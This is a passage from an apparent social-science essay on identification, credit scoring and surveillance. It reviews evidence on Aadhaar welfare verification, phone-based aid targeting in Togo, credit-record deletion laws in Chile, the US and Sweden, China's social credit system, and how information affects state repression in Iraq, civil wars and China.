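*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), the published version of the study, estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point. These losses are called exclusion errors. Some families lost their ration cards altogether. In March 2017, Jharkhand's chief secretary announced that the state would cancel every ration card not linked to Aadhaar. According to The Wire, the state's food minister confirmed that one family, in which someone later died, had its card cancelled for this reason.

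A government that looked only at its own accounts would have misjudged both trials. In Andhra Pradesh spending didn't change, so the cards would have seemed useless. In Jharkhand spending fell sharply, and an official could have counted the whole drop as prevented fraud. A family that goes home without grain looks the same in the dealer's records as a fake customer who has stopped coming, and no one could have distinguished the two without the household surveys.

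### Finding the poor by phone

An office can use fingerprints to identify people it has already classified as poor, but not to find out who is poor. Togo's government had this problem in 2020, when it wanted to give emergency cash to people hurt by the Covid lockdowns. It had no register of household incomes, and its last census was nine years old. At first it used the electoral roll, which recorded occupations, to pay informal workers around the capital.

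Aiken, Bellue and colleagues developed another method with the government for the countryside, described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They used satellite images to help choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (its smallest districts). They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards and trained a model to predict poverty from records of phone use. The model gave every active subscriber a score, and the programme paid those whose scores suggested they were the poorest. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021), another paper from the project, describes how people registered by text menu on any basic phone and, if successful, got five monthly payments through it.

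The programme could afford to pay 29% of people in these cantons. The table shows what percentage of the poorest 29% each method would have missed, first in the rural programme and then in a simulated national one.

| Method | Missed, rural programme | Missed, national simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
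| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Household survey of assets and circumstances | no data | 37% |

The phone method beat the geographic options that the government had considered, by a wide margin in the rural programme but only slightly in some national comparisons. It did much better than the original rule, which had a different aim and was worse than a lottery at reaching the poorest. A proper household survey would have easily beaten the phone method, but Togo didn't have one. The rural figures also depend on a rough measure of poverty. Phone interviews were too short to record what people consumed, so the researchers estimated it from other answers.

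More importantly, the 53% covers only phone users. In rural Togo, about 71% of men owned a phone in 2018–19, but only 33% of women did. About 77% of rural households had at least one phone, and several people could register through the same phone with their own SIM cards, so some people without a phone could borrow one. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. This is reassuring about the model, but it doesn't cover women who were never scored because they had no phone or SIM card.

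Other steps excluded people too. Applicants needed a voter card, and only about 40% of eligible people tried to register. Of those who tried, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. If these steps were independent of the model's errors, about 14% of the poorest would have got through all three (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47). This is a rough estimate because the steps overlap, but it suggests that a better model alone would have left most of the poorest without help.

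The phone method could also quickly lose nearly all its advantage over targeting by geography. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people dropped by 10–14%. To stay legible in this way, a population has to keep producing fresh data and someone has to keep surveying it. A July 2026 review, *Poverty Mapping*, still relies on these Togo results as its main evidence from a working aid programme.

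### Ways to claim and conditions for keeping

Fingerprint checks reduced theft in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand, but the two states differed in how they treated people the system failed to recognise. In Andhra Pradesh, the cards made it easier for workers to claim wages but were never compulsory, and if a scanner failed, a trusted local official could approve the payment. In Jharkhand, families already collecting grain had to link to Aadhaar to keep receiving it. The main fallback was a password sent by text message, which was little use to someone without a phone.

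As in the threshold model, the outcome depends heavily on what the overseer does when it knows nothing about a person. If it pays anyway, a record can only help. If it refuses, everyone needs a record just to stay where they were, and the people least likely to have one are often those who most need the benefit. (Lenders face a similar choice about applicants with no credit history.)

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to political priorities. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, and left the money it recovered with workers and pensioners. Jharkhand, under pressure from the national government, wanted to save money. They don't think weak administration was the main problem, since Jharkhand had machines in over 90% of its shops within six months. This explanation fits the one about conditions, because a government can save money only by refusing somebody.

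Comparing two states can't settle the matter, though. Andhra Pradesh's programme paid cash, while Jharkhand's handed out grain through dealers, who could pass their own losses on to customers. Andhra Pradesh also moved much more slowly and had years to fix mistakes. The best evidence comes from within each state. In Jharkhand the first stage particularly hurt households without an Aadhaar link, while in Andhra Pradesh villagers without a card still got their wages sooner.

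Defenders of Aadhaar can fairly say that many of Jharkhand's problems were temporary. More than 98% of ration cards there are now linked to it. In a large 2019 survey that Muralidharan and colleagues review, 1.5% of people reported losing food rations because of Aadhaar, compared with 3.2% for other reasons. For the work scheme, the figures were 1% and 31%. Even among people who had lost a service because of Aadhaar, 67% said they were satisfied with Aadhaar. But 2% of India's population is more than 20 million people, and homeless people are among those most likely to be affected. As coverage approaches 100%, officials may become less willing to make exceptions for the few people it leaves out.

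Szreter's case for parish registers does not automatically extend to fingerprints. Breckenridge (2021), in *Documentary government and mathematical identification*, argues that biometric systems are an alternative to written civil registration rather than its next stage. Parish registers recorded parents and marriages, and a family could use those records in court against a relative or a neighbouring parish. A fingerprint match shows only that the person at the counter is the one who enrolled. That is most useful to whoever runs the counter, unless the system also gives people something they can claim and a way to appeal.

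A valid Aadhaar number and a matching fingerprint also can't help someone whom the state has never put on the list of beneficiaries. The India Forum's *Frozen in Place* (2025) criticises India's welfare system for putting verification ahead of inclusion and for using outdated population data to limit access to food and health benefits.

Togo's programme took nothing away from the people it missed, since the payments were new, but it gave people without phones no other way to claim. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), researchers testing phone-based targeting in Afghanistan did the opposite. They gave households without phones first priority, treating a missing record as a sign of need. This seems a sensible default for an anti-poverty programme, but they could apply it only because a household survey had already found those families.

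## Do credit scores help the people they describe?

The Afghan programme took a missing record as a sign of need, but lenders usually take it as a reason to refuse a loan, because they can lose the whole sum and earn only the interest. A readable record may therefore get someone a loan they would otherwise be refused. But the record also shows their missed payments, and employers and landlords may read it too. Several governments have made credit bureaus (the firms that keep these records) delete some of their data, and economists have used the deletions to work out who gains and who loses from being legible to lenders.

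### From the loan officer to the score

For much of the twentieth century, an American who wanted a loan had to convince a loan officer. The officer might know the applicant's family or telephone her employer, but he might also judge her by her accent or skin colour. Two officers could reach opposite decisions about the same applicant. An officer's knowledge was local, like a village's own units for measuring land, so it was of little use to a lender in another city.

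A credit score is a number that any lender can use from a distance. To make one, a developer takes a large set of old credit files, notes which borrowers later fell at least 90 days behind on a payment, and fits a model that predicts this from what the files held beforehand. The main ingredients are the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, how much of their available credit people use, and the mix of loan types. American law forbids lenders to use race, gender or marital status. The developer then converts the predicted odds into points:

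score = a + b × ln(odds of repaying)

Suppose the developer chooses a and b so that, at a score of 660, 30 people repay for each one who defaults, and every extra 20 points doubles those odds. At 700 the odds are then 120 to 1, and the chance of default is 0.8%, compared with 3.2% at 660. The lender sets its cut-off at the score where it expects interest to cover losses. This is the threshold model again, except that here most people want the overseer to act.

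### Adults without a score

In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, estimated that 26 million American adults had no credit record in 2010. That figure is still cited, but it was about double the correct number. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) revises it to 13.5 million, because the bureau's sample had left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. By 2020 the number had fallen to 7 million.

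| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction makes less difference to borrowers than it appears to, because most of the people it moved out of the first row went into the second, and a lender that relies on scores may still turn them away. The two rows together put the share of adults without a score in 2010 at 18.5%, compared with 19.3% in the first estimate. Over the following decade the share actually fell, to 12.5%, or about 32 million people.

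### Why a thin file makes a score noisy

Many people with credit scores have thin files, which contain too little history to score reliably. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to property and marketing records to test how well a widely used score predicted default. When a mortgage application had failed, they checked whether the applicant fell behind on other debts in the next two years.

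They measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing would get 0.5 and perfect prediction would get 1. Accuracy was 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts but only 0.72 for people with one or two. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have so few accounts. Overall, accuracy was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

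Although these errors run in both directions, they still hurt some applicants on average, because a sensible lender relies less on a score it knows is noisy and more on the average for similar applicants. Suppose that average is 640, the lender requires an estimate of at least 680, and a woman has a score of 720. If she has a thick file, the lender might put 80% of the weight on her own score, which gives an estimate of 704, and she gets the loan. If she has a thin file, it might put only 40% of the weight on her score, which gives 672, and it turns her down.

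In a pool that averages 700, noise has the opposite effect. Someone with a score of 660 would be rated 684 and get a loan if their file were thin, but would be rated 668 and refused if it were thick. So noise hurts reliable people in groups that lenders distrust and helps unreliable people in groups they trust.

A better algorithm doesn't seem to solve this. Blattner and Nelson trained their own machine learning models on 219 variables, fitted separate models for disadvantaged groups, and tried giving those groups more weight in training, but the gap in accuracy barely changed. About half of it came from disadvantaged groups' credit files, which were thinner and less varied and showed more past defaults. The rest was mostly among people with no defaults on file, perhaps because poorer people's incomes are more volatile, which makes a first missed payment harder to predict. In their model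 of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would close up to half of the gap in approval rates. Loan refusals also perpetuate the problem, because people who can't borrow have no way to build a thicker file.

### Bank accounts and phone calls

If a lack of data is the constraint, lenders can look for more. The credit bureau Experian has let Americans add their utility and phone payments to their files since 2019, and some lenders now ask to see an applicant's bank transactions. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, tested data from six lenders in 2019 and found that measures drawn from bank accounts generally predicted default about as well as traditional scores. Daniel Björkegren and Darrell Grissen (2020) predicted default from a South American phone company's call records. The fifth of customers their model rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default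 as the fifth it rated safest, and the model worked about as well on people with no financial history.

The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) describes four groups of Americans as most likely to benefit from such data: 7 million with no record, 25 million with thin files, 63 million with subprime scores and 38 million just below prime. Together they make up about half of all adults. They can't all benefit, because more data will show that some people with low scores are safer borrowers than they look and that others are riskier.

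New data may also add little. When Blattner and Nelson gave their models records of payday loans, which mainstream bureaus often lack, the gap between groups didn't shrink. Besides repayment history, a bank statement can reveal a person's rent, doctor, church and drinking habits. Sharing it is voluntary in principle, though lenders may come to read a refusal as a bad sign.

### Chile deletes three million defaults

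Chile tried the opposite, deleting records. In February 2012 its Congress ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of anyone whose unpaid debts totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000. This gave a clean file to 2.8 million people, 21% of adults. Many had supposedly fallen behind because of the 2010 earthquake. The deletion happened only once, and bureaus kept recording new defaults. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans through their regulator, but could no longer see who owed money to a department store or an electricity company.

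Borrowing by people whose records were deleted rose by 46% relative to borrowing by people who had none. This doesn't show that the law succeeded, because the figure would be large even if the first group had gained nothing and the second had lost a great deal. To separate gains from losses, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, trained one model to predict each borrower's chance of default with the deleted records and another to predict it without them. The difference between the two predictions showed whom the law had made look riskier or safer, and by how much. The researchers then used the third or so of borrowers whose predicted risk had hardly changed as a comparison group.

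The law raised the predicted risk of about 2.1 million people by about 22%, and they borrowed 6.4% less. It lowered the predicted risk of about 600,000 others, who borrowed 11.8% more. Because the first group was much larger, total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. Interest rates on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26%, while rates on large loans didn't change.

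The method assumes that deletion did not affect the comparison group. Liberman and colleagues checked this among people with unpaid debts just above or below the 2.5 million peso limit. Deletion made no difference to borrowing among those whose predicted risk had barely changed.

When records of defaults were deleted, poorer people were over-represented among both those who gained most and those who lost most. Lenders could no longer tell a poor borrower with one small loan from a defaulter, whereas a rich borrower with a mortgage had plenty of other information on file. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* (2019), borrowing fell by 9% among people from lower social classes, compared with 6% among wealthier people.

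Less borrowing isn't always harmful, and Liberman and colleagues are less certain about the effect on welfare than about the amounts borrowed. If lenders charge roughly what loans cost them, the value lost because worthwhile loans weren't made rose by 66%. But if lenders were making high profits, especially from people with past defaults, the deletion could have had no net effect on welfare or done some good.

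They also simulated a law that hid borrowers' gender from banks. Women made up 98% of the people it would make look much riskier. Chilean women were apparently better at repaying than men with similar files, so a rule that sounds like protection against discrimination would have taken an advantage away from some of them.

### Suspicion moves to people who look similar

Suppose 100 applicants look identical to a lender except that 20 have a past default on record. Of those 20, 30% would default again, compared with 5% of the other 80. If the default records are deleted, all 100 applicants appear to have a 10% chance of defaulting (6 defaults from the first group and 4 from the second). A lender that accepts risks up to 12% would then make 100 loans instead of 80, while one that accepts risks only up to 8% would go from 80 loans to none.

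Real lenders mostly adjust limits and interest rates, so the effects are less dramatic, but the direction is the same. The visible records of the 20 had protected the 80, whose own files and behavior haven't changed.

Whether a deletion does more good than harm therefore depends on whose records it removes and how much lenders needed them. Madeira's *The impact of information laws on consumer credit access* compares the 2012 law with two earlier Chilean ones. A 2010 law deleted the records of arrears for people who had recently lost their jobs, and increased access to loans, total credit and welfare. A 2011 law stopped scores from counting how often a person had applied for credit, and had little effect on welfare. The 2012 law reduced access to loans, total credit and welfare. Madeira's explanation is that hiding information can help if it doesn't much weaken people's incentive to repay.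 It may also matter that a payment missed after a layoff is weaker evidence about someone's reliability than one missed in ordinary times.

Such a law worked less well for unemployed people looking for work. In *Labor market effects of deleting delinquencies*, Maturana, Nickerson and Truffa (2026) studied a nationwide Chilean policy that temporarily hid unemployed workers' recent arrears from employers. Low-income workers, particularly women and the young, then spent longer out of work. This was probably because employers again couldn't tell who had a clean history, so the policy harmed workers with clean histories while benefiting the others.

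The United States is a milder case. In July 2017, its three national credit bureaus removed all court judgments over unpaid debts and about half of all tax liens (government claims on the property of people who owe tax) from their files, after state prosecutors complained about inaccuracies. Of people with scores of 700 or below, 11.8% had such a record. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (Fulford and Nagypál, 2020) estimates that removing it made these people 2.3 percentage points more likely to have a credit card after a year and 1.3 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card debt grew about as fast as their credit limits, so it is unclear whether they ended up better off.

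To find how deletion affected others, Fulford and Nagypál compared people with clean files in different states and score ranges. Where many neighbours in the same score range had lost a record, a clean file no longer helped much, and credit shifted from these people to those in places where few had lost one. They found no sizeable change in total credit. Another version of *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports smaller gains for the people whose records disappeared (1.2 and 0.5 points), but finds that low scorers as a whole gained, as did people in areas where many African Americans live. So deletion consistently moves credit between people, but the losses don't always exceed the gains the way they did in Chile.

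### When employers read the file

Sweden's credit bureaus used to delete a missed payment on 31 December of the third year after it happened. In October 2003, largely because of a computer upgrade, they began deleting it exactly three years after it happened. A default from February 2000 therefore stayed on record for three years and eight months, while one from February 2001 stayed for three years. The change made little difference to people who defaulted in November. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used these differences to measure how much these records hurt people who had borrowed from pawnbrokers, a group with few other ways to impress an employer.

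People whose default marks disappeared sooner were about 3 percentage points more likely to have a job that year. Deleting a mark one year earlier raised annual wages by about $1,000, four times the increase in credit. Losing access to jobs may have been the most harmful consequence of a default.

This seems to be because employers check credit records. Employers and other firms vetting job applicants made about 15% of all enquiries to the leading Swedish bureau. Banks could see how many payments a person had missed, but employers saw only a flag showing whether the person had missed any. When the flag disappeared, people with few missed payments got no extra credit, because banks already knew they were fairly safe. But they gained as much at work as people with many missed payments did, which suggests that employers had been treating the two groups alike. The more reliable defaulters therefore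 suffered because employers saw a less detailed version of their record than banks did.

This result is compatible with Chile's because Bos and colleagues measured the gain to people whose flags disappeared, which corresponds to the 46% in Chile rather than the 3.5% fall. Some of those people may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants who had never defaulted.

Evidence from American states that banned employers from checking credit reports is mixed. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, found that the bans made unemployed people who had struggled to pay their bills 25% more likely to find a job. But Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans reduced Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by 3 percentage points. Many people had expected the bans to help Black applicants, because they have worse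 credit on average. Bartik and Nelson attribute the result to employers relying more on interviews and other ways of judging applicants, which are even less accurate for Black candidates. Clifford and Shoag, in *“No More Credit Score”*, found that employers asked for more education and experience instead. Jobs increased in neighbourhoods with the lowest scores, but people under 22, Black workers and people with middling-to-low scores did relatively worse.

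If a ban takes away credit scores, employers and lenders will base their decisions on something else, such as a loan officer's judgment. That may be worse for the people the ban was supposed to protect.

### Scores and life chances

These studies are mostly about who gains when a market has more or less information. The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy think this focus is too narrow. In *The Ordinal Society* (2024) they argue that organisations which collect data on everyone end up ranking everyone, and that the rankings increasingly determine people's "life chances", Max Weber's term for the opportunities that a person's market position gives them. Two people with the same job and wages may pay different prices for a loan, a car or insurance because an algorithm has put them in different classes. The ranking seems deserved because it is based on what each person did.

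Besides lenders, American landlords, insurers, and phone and utility companies use credit reports. Corbae and Glover, in *Employer Credit Checks*, show how people could be trapped when employers check credit too. A worker who defaults struggles to find a job, and without a job she can't repair her credit. In their simulated economy, the resulting loss is equivalent to 2.3% of wages a month over ten years.

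Whether a credit record deserves this role depends on whether it predicts anything about work, which is doubtful. *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, by Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, found that a past bankruptcy strongly predicted trouble with later loans but did not predict job performance after accounting for basic characteristics. Bartik and Nelson's result suggests, however, that even a poor signal can be fairer to some applicants than the interview that replaces it.

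The critique is strongest on how little people can do about their classification. A borrower can't argue with a score as she could with a loan officer, and the firms that hold her file sell to lenders. According to PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave*, about 5.8 million of the 6.6 million complaints that Americans sent the CFPB in 2025 concerned credit or consumer reporting. Complaints have roughly doubled each year since 2023, though a complaint doesn't prove that a file was wrong.

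### China's blacklists and Europe's ban

China's social credit system, which the State Council set out in a 2014 plan, is a collection of registers and blacklists belonging to different agencies. Much of it concerns whether companies pay their taxes or meet safety rules. There is no single national score for every citizen, though foreign accounts often describe one. The best-known list of individuals is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have failed to obey a court judgment, typically an order to pay a debt. They can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets until they comply.

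Some towns did give residents points. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started everyone at 1,000 and took points away for offences such as traffic violations. In 2019 the national planning agency said that towns could use local scores to reward people but not to punish them. In March 2025 the country's leadership issued 23 measures to extend and standardise the system. The measures also called for easier ways for people to clear their records.

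In January 2026, China's central bank also began hiding some overdue personal debts in its credit register, which is separate from the court's blacklist. The policy covers debts of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 that the borrower repaid in full by the end of March 2026. Unlike Chile's law, it helps only people who repaid, so lenders have less reason to distrust everyone with a clean file.

The court's blacklist keeps people off trains because of unpaid debts. The European Union's AI Act targets this kind of link between unrelated parts of life. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. The ban applies to companies as well as governments. One example in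 the European Commission's guidelines is an insurer that uses unrelated spending data from a bank to set the price of life insurance.

Ordinary credit scoring remains legal. The Act classes it as high-risk, which subjects it to rules on data quality and human oversight. A lender that judges borrowers on their past loans is using the data in the setting it came from. An employer that rejected a warehouse worker because of an AI score built from the same loans would be much closer to what the Act prohibits. Courts will have to decide how closely a debt and a job are related.

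## Do governments that can identify opponents repress more or less?

A dictator who can't tell his opponents from everyone else can punish whole groups in the hope of hitting the right people, or spend money to keep everybody reasonably content. Learning who his opponents are might lead him to punish fewer people if he used to punish whole groups, or more if he used to rely on spending. Research on Iraq and on civil wars mostly describes rulers and armies that used violence indiscriminately because they knew too little, while research on China describes local governments that arrested more people once they knew more.

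### Sunni officers and Kurdish villages

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Americans obtained files from the headquarters of the ruling Ba'th Party. The political scientist Lisa Blaydes used them in *State of Repression* (2018) to study how Saddam Hussein's regime treated different communities. She argues that it punished individuals where it could monitor people closely and whole groups where it couldn't. According to a review of the book, she calls a community "culturally distant" if it lived far from the regime's core supporters or spoke a different language, since both made it harder to monitor.

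Saddam's core supporters were Sunni Arab tribes around his home town of Tikrit, and the army also favoured Sunnis from other provinces. In the 1990s, sanctions forced Saddam to shrink the army, and several tribes in Ninewa and Anbar provinces lost their privileges. Some of their members attempted coups and assassinations. According to Musings on Iraq's *Review Lisa Blaydes, State Of Repression, Iraq Under Saddam Hussein* (2025), these all failed because the regime could easily watch these communities. It largely knew who was responsible and punished those officers and their families.

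The Kurds lived in the mountains under many chiefs, and the Iraqi regime could seldom tell which Kurds were helping the rebels. At the end of the Iran–Iraq War, it attacked them as a group in the Anfal campaign, deporting whole communities, carrying out mass executions and using chemical weapons. The regime also struggled to track the networks of Shiite clerics, which ran through families and included foreign students. When followers of Ayatollah Mohammed Sadiq al-Sadr rioted after his assassination in the 1990s, the regime punished them collectively too.

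Collective punishment hurt the regime politically. Blaydes argues that Anfal united Kurds who had been deeply divided, and that punishing Sadr's followers strengthened their loyalty to his family. His son Moqtada led a mass movement after 2003. So although opacity exposed the Kurds to terrible violence, it left them better able to act together. People under close individual surveillance tended instead to distrust one another, and the Sunni tribes, which escaped collective punishment, could not organise a successful coup.

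Ignorance alone may not explain the difference in Iraq, though. The regime also recruited from the communities it knew most about, and it could hardly have bombed them without wrecking its own army. The Kurds were fighting an armed rebellion, which is a different threat from a plot by a few officers. Saddam may have treated them worse because he knew less about them, because he trusted them less, or both.

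### What armies do when nobody will inform

Civil wars allow a somewhat better comparison, because the same army often faces similar villages but knows more about some than others. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, summarises a theory he first set out in 2006. An armed group wants to stop civilians from helping the other side, and its threats work best if they depend on what people do. If soldiers burn a village whichever side its people helped, the villagers gain nothing by staying loyal and may turn to the rival group for protection.

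An armed group needs names to punish only the people who helped its enemy, and those names usually come from neighbours. Neighbours will inform only if the group controls the area well enough to protect them from revenge. Kalyvas therefore expects targeted violence to be most common where one side has most but not all of the control. He expects less of it under full control, because few people dare to help the enemy, and in evenly contested areas, because few dare to inform. He expects indiscriminate violence where an armed group has hardly any control.

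The US military's records on Vietnamese hamlets fit this quite well. The Vietcong used targeted violence much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in contested ones or ones they controlled completely. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily the hamlets under complete Vietcong control, where they had the least chance of identifying individual opponents. In an unpublished 2012 paper that Kalyvas reviews, Rex Douglass found that communities that gave the government more information suffered more targeted violence and less indiscriminate violence. This is about the most direct evidence that an army substitutes targeted violence for indiscriminate violence when it has better information, though it doesn't show whether fewer people suffered overall.

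Indiscriminate violence also requires few resources. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that armies use it for this reason even when it drives civilians to the enemy, and that most eventually switch to targeted violence. Douglass suggests that indiscriminate violence may help armies target people, because a credible threat of random attack can frighten civilians into informing on others.

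Something similar seems to have happened in Syria when the government lost a source of information by shutting down the internet. The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied 13 of these shutdowns, according to Abu Aardvark's *Repression in the Digital Age*, a review of her 2024 book of the same name. During shutdowns, the regime tended to kill more people and to choose them less carefully. Gohdes thinks this was because it could no longer track its opponents online. But governments may also cut the internet because they are about to attack, so some of the extra killing might have happened even with the internet on.

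Two other cases Kalyvas discusses fit less well. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, violence became more targeted as right-wing paramilitaries took over rebel neighbourhoods. But the paramilitaries used more violence than the theory predicts in the areas they already controlled, because they were running protection rackets, selling stolen fuel and enforcing new rules of conduct. In the Spanish Civil War, neither side depended much on informers behind its own front line, but both killed many civilians there. Laia Balcells found that the first killings were most frequent where left and right had won similar shares of the pre-war vote. Neither army was short of information, so better information would not have stopped the killings.

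### Buying off moderates or arresting radicals

Most dictatorships are not at war with their populations most of the time. The political scientist Xu Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that when a stable dictatorship has better information about its citizens, most of them are worse off.

Opponents of the regime include a few radicals, who are willing to organise protests, and many moderates, who might join one. A protest is unlikely to succeed without both groups. The ruler would like to arrest the radicals but struggles to identify them, because people hide opinions that could send them to prison. Arresting people indiscriminately would damage the economy and might provoke the uprising he fears. Bribing radicals individually is expensive, and they might take the money and protest anyway.

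A ruler who can't tell moderates from radicals can still win over the moderates with public goods such as clinics, welfare payments and farm investment, because these reach everyone. They won't satisfy the radicals, but radicals without followers are much less dangerous. When surveillance makes the police likely enough to find the radicals, arresting them becomes the cheaper way to keep the peace, and the ruler no longer has to be as generous to everyone else.

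A calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose a county has 10,000 people, and an uprising that would cost its ruler 5 million yuan is certain unless he does something. Public goods worth 100 yuan per person would prevent it for 1 million. A round of arrests costs only 200,000, but it works only if the police find the radicals, which they do with probability q. The expected cost of relying on arrests is then

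200,000 + (1 − q) × 5,000,000

If q is 70%, this comes to 1.7 million yuan, so he pays for public goods, but if q is 90%, it comes to 700,000 yuan, so he makes arrests. He switches to arrests when q passes 84%. The radicals then lose their freedom, and all 10,000 people lose 100 yuan each of public goods, including regime supporters whom nobody suspected. In the threshold model, this ruler would have left everyone alone if he had no information, but a count of interventions would miss the lost spending.

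Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that can't fund themselves with oil or similar income and that want to prevent mass protest. He also thinks surveillance may reduce the most violent kinds of repression, because a government that stops protests early has less need to shoot at crowds. Research he cites found that communist Bulgaria's security service moved from mass repression to surveillance and targeted repression as it gathered more detailed information on citizens.

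### China's Golden Shield

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked local population databases to identity card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who could stop the journey. A second phase added street cameras, which later gained facial recognition.

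Local governments adopted the system at different times. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures for completing the first phase, and Xu infers that the other 280 or so finished later. For the second phase, the ministry chose about 660 pilot counties, whose cameras began operating in 2008, 2010 or 2012. County governments decide much of their own spending, and officials' careers depend partly on keeping order, so Xu treats counties like small states.

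He estimated the effects in two main ways. The first compares changes over time in counties with and without the system, which cancels out permanent differences between counties. The second controls for how much a county spent, or how many people it detained, in the previous year, because places with more unrest may have got the system sooner. If either model is right, the true effect should lie between the two estimates.

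| Effect of the system | Comparing changes over time | Allowing for the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts (first phase) | +11.6% | +3.6% |
| Political detentions per county per year (second phase) | +0.095 | +0.084 |
| The same, without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang | +0.109 | +0.042 |

Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling, since counties averaged 0.13 detentions a year. That is about one extra detention per county every ten years, or roughly 63 a year across the 660 pilot counties. The data come from a US government commission's list of political prisoners, which leaves out anyone whose arrest never became known abroad, so the real number is probably higher. By 2017, the pilot counties no longer had more detentions than the others. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide,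 but he couldn't test either explanation.

Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, while the effect on education spending was too small to distinguish from zero. Together, the shortfalls were about 60% larger than the rise in security spending. Counties therefore did more than shift money to security, which fits the idea that they no longer needed to spend as much to win goodwill. In the second phase, pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected but no fewer school pupils or welfare centres.

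The evidence on detentions is stronger than the evidence on public goods. Pilot and non-pilot counties had nearly identical trends in detentions before the cameras were installed. The first-phase spending data end in 2007, only two years after the system was complete, and the prefectures that won awards may have had unusually ambitious officials. Xu also treats smaller harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops as a sign that the government invested less in farming, but pilot counties may have been turning farmland into suburbs faster.

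### Do cameras deter protesters or help police find them?

Xu measured what local governments did, but not whether it worked. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched reports of unrest across China with police contracts for facial recognition. Police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest.

Comparing places with and without facial recognition would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead, because people are more likely to protest in some conditions than in others. Weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in places where police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other parts of government made no such difference, which suggests that the effect was not just due to these places being richer or better run. Police forces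 with more facial recognition also hired fewer new staff, and a larger share of those they hired were skilled desk workers.

This is good evidence that the technology suppresses protest, but it doesn't show how. People might stay at home because they can see a camera, or because police have already detained the organiser. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), a conference paper, tries to separate these explanations. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China, and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Where cameras were densest, there were fewer protests within 200 metres, with some sign that people had moved a little further away. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests in a city, but cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras.

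The researchers conclude that most of the effect comes from police identifying organisers and stopping them in advance. These findings are associations, not experimental results. But if the conclusion is right, Foucault's account of prisoners who behave because someone might be watching fits Chinese protesters poorly, because the protesters seem to care more about whether the police can identify them.

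Survey evidence is similar. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan used two national surveys that happened to coincide with pilot surveillance projects. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant at first, but the effect faded, and adding more surveillance did not sustain it. Chen and Zhan think people get used to being watched and revise their estimate of the risk of breaking rules. Someone who jaywalks under a new camera and hears nothing from the police will probably do it again.

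People may also object more once they know what the surveillance is for. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with over 2,000 respondents in China. Respondents who were made aware that the state meant to monitor the population and repress particular people supported surveillance less, especially intrusive kinds such as smartphone monitoring. This gives a government a reason to be vague about its aims and to make arrests quietly, as Xu also argues.

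### A list of voters and a network of informers

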